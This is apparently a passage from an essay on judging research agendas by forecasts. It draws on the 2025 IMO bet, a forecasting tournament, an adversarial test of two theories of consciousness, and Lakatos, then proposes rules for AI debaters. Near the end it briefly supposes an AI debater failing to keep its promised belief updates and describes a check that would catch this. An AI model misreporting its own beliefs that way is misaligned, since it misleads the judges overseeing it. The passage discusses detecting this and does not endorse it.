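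A commenter under Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market then resolved yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a ruling, and the market's resolution did not require one. Both systems had existed before the contest, so the argument about the deadline did not matter. Neither solved problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's definition, so the event he had put at 4% did not happen.

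Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% had a Brier score of 0.71, and Christiano's 8% had a score of 0.85. Lower scores are better, so both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

People disagreed at once about what the result meant. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant said the headline would surprise no one who had been paying attention. Others pointed out that the Manifold price was at about 40% just before the announcement, down from about 85% earlier. Under Christiano's original post, another reader admitted losing track of which theories of AI had produced the original disagreement.

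The way the systems won makes Christiano's planned update harder to apply. He had said a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff speed more than the steady scaling of machine learning does. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in an easy year. OpenAI instead credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model worked on its answers. Someone who believes in steady scaling could count that as support, even though the result went against Christiano's forecast.

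*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the medals revealed little about AI's abilities because no problem that year fell between what AI could already solve and what almost nobody can solve. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that the systems solved had ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth had a rating of 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its AlphaProof system had solved a 40 in 2024.

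Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the systems produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission per problem. Before the contest, it had explained in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* which results would be informative and which would merely attract attention. That makes its verdict more credible than an explanation offered only afterward.

Anyone who bet on a medal was partly betting on which problems the organisers would choose. Christiano estimated that the kinds of problem AI could solve in 2024 would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. A milestone for a research agenda can depend on luck in the same way. If the auditor in question 1 happens to plant behaviours that are easy to find, the translation tool will pass without having improved. The auditor could reduce this risk by also running last year's tool on the same ten models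 and reporting both scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Yudkowsky and Christiano were two people forecasting one question, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A laboratory could likewise reward debaters for how much they improve the judge's forecasts.

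The arguments changed few minds. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that there were large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament. Participants in the institute's later *Roots of Disagreement* project had far more time each, but their estimates moved only slightly.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had been almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The questions could still distinguish levels of skill, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than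 the typical individual by about one standard deviation, a far larger gain than a laboratory would have made by choosing between the groups.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The last column applies Christiano's measure of credit.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Credit to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
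| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average or total | 9.7% | 24.6% | 6.0 bits |

Six bits of evidence would turn even odds into about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But adding the four results this way is only right if they were independent, and all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been four measurements of that same trend, the credit would be closer to one or two bits.

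On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. This suggests that the experts' better results on AI may reflect optimism about their field rather than a better understanding of it. A laboratory should likewise suspect that a debater that does well in a year of rapid progress may just be optimistic.

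Accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so we can't use these scores to decide whose long-term views to trust. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would put the experts 3.2 bits ahead on this question and a no would put them 0.12 bits behind, although the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion.

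### Two theories of consciousness

Participants in the tournament answered questions about the world at large. A group of neuroscientists tried something closer to a debate over research agendas. They asked supporters of two theories what each theory predicted, then tested those predictions.

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this broadcast. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the cortex.

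*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for testing global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Leading supporters of both theories were among its authors. They had agreed with neutral researchers on rival predictions, what would count as a pass or a fail, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then did the research. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

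The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. The teams scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity precisely, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows precisely when it occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. At least two laboratories used each method. For both kinds of scan, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and then tested the predictions on the rest. They made every image easy to see so that neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint signal.

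| What the experiment tested | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | At the back, with the front adding nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | The back held both the category and the orientation of images. The front held the category, but almost nothing about orientation. |
| How the brain maintains an image | Steady activity at the back while the image lasts | Short bursts at the front when the image appears and when it disappears | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration. At the front, none of 655 showed both bursts. |
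| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Areas at the back with the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory. An exploratory one fitted the workspace prediction. |

Integrated information theory passed the agreed test on the second row, but the recordings did not show the sustained synchrony it needed on the third. Its supporters have a possible excuse, because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The missing second burst is harder for supporters of workspace theory to explain away, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared, and the same analysis found the predicted pair of bursts in 10 electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

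The argument continued, and it had become bitter before the paper came out. In September 2023, a few months after the teams first presented results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core.

In 2025, Ferrante and colleagues set out the challenges to each theory, let each side add its own interpretation, and invited readers to weigh the evidence rather than giving a verdict. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that workspace supporters have published their own reading of the data. They also point out that other theories share some of the failed predictions, so the experiment counts against a type of prediction more than against one theory. Supporters of both theories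 have since helped write *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which plans further experiments on monkeys and mice.

### Why a failed prediction rarely ends a research programme

Ferrante and colleagues had expected that supporters could adjust a theory after a failed prediction. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about which parts of the brain implement it. The experiment could test only the proposal. A supporter of workspace theory can therefore accept the results and keep the theory by placing part of the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex.

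The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also takes assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all human knowledge in 1951, claiming that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

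Probabilities can limit how freely a debater uses this escape. Suppose the full-explanation debater is 60% confident in its core belief, that people can fully explain large models. To derive a forecast for question 3 from that belief, it also has to assume that ten researchers, one year and 30-word descriptions are enough. If the core belief and these side assumptions are all true, the team will reach the milestone. If any of them is false, the team still has a 20% chance of reaching it. The table treats the core belief and the side assumptions as independent.

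| Confidence in the side assumptions | Implied forecast for question 3 | Confidence in the core belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 53% |
| 50% | 44% | 43% |
| 83% | 60% | 20% |

A debater that seriously doubts the side assumptions can keep most of its confidence in the core belief after a failure, but it should have given the milestone a low probability. In the running example it gave the milestone 60%, which makes sense only if it was about 83% sure of the side assumptions. A failure should therefore reduce its confidence in the core belief from 60% to 20%. Saying in December that 30 words were never likely to be enough would contradict its January forecast.

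The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a theory that survives its failures. He described research programmes as having a hard core that supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He thought it was often reasonable to hold on to the core. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They tried the same approach with Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which nobody found. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 without an extra planet.

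Lakatos considered a research programme progressive if its adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if it only explained results after they arrived. By this standard, a single failure decides little, and supporters have good reason to abandon a programme only when a rival has the better record over time. Ferrante and colleagues used this approach in their experiment and treated failed predictions as more informative than confirmed ones.

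The olympiad gold is a weak success by this standard. A new prediction counts most when one side expects the event and the other doesn't, and Yudkowsky had given the gold only a 16% chance. Suppose one debater gives a milestone 70% and its opponent gives it 20%. The first debater would gain log₂(0.70 / 0.20), or 1.8 bits, if the milestone were reached, and lose log₂(0.80 / 0.30), or 1.4 bits, if it were not. A laboratory could add up these scores over several years as a rough record of which programme keeps predicting things that its rival does not.

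Critics, including the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so nobody can say when its supporters become unreasonable. Lakatos accepted that people may stay with such a programme if they are open about the risk, but he added that research foundations should refuse to fund it. A laboratory is in the same position as a foundation, so it can move money away from an agenda without proving that the agenda is hopeless.

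### Terms to fix before the answers arrive

Many of the later arguments in these cases were about things the two sides could have written down at the start. The simplest of these is what counts as the event. Christiano's terms for the 2025 olympiad show how much a short question can leave open, and he and Yudkowsky could have agreed on them in 2022. A laboratory should have both debaters approve a single wording of the question and name one person to rule on unclear cases.

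Each debater should also say how far it will change its mind, for every answer and not only for the surprising one. Christiano stated that a gold would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Since he gave a gold an 8% chance, his numbers also fix what should have followed if no AI had won:

(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 23.7%

He didn't state this second number, but anyone can work it out. A debater that says a success would raise its confidence but a failure wouldn't change it has given inconsistent answers, and the judge can point this out during the debate.

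The list of possible answers should include partial successes. Christiano's list did, and the result was close to his case of a gold medal without solving the hardest problem. But his list did not cover how the AI might win, which turned out to matter. For question 3, the debaters could state separate updates for a team that describes 95% of neurons with its original method and for one that succeeds by switching methods.

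Each side should also state the other assumptions its predictions depend on, with a probability for each, and both sides should agree on a way to check that the test works. The workspace result was informative because the same analysis found the predicted bursts elsewhere in the brain, which showed that it could detect them. For question 3, the auditor could mix in some artificial neurons with simple, known functions. If raters can't predict those from accurate descriptions, the problem is with the raters or the passages, and the result is little evidence about the agenda.

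After a failure, a debater that wants to keep its core belief should have to say which assumption it is giving up and what the revised view predicts for next year. If the full-explanation debater blames the 30-word limit, both it and its opponent should forecast what happens with 60 words. These forecasts make it possible to apply Lakatos's standard to the revised view.

Nobody can force a person to keep a promise about their own beliefs, but a laboratory can at least check whether an AI debater has kept one by showing a saved copy of the model the result and asking for its probabilities again. If the debater promised to lower its probability from 60% to 20% and the copy still gives 55%, the judge should trust its next promise less. A debater that expects this check may promise only very small changes, but this would show the judge, before the laboratory spends anything, that the debater's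 milestones have little to do with why it favours the agenda.
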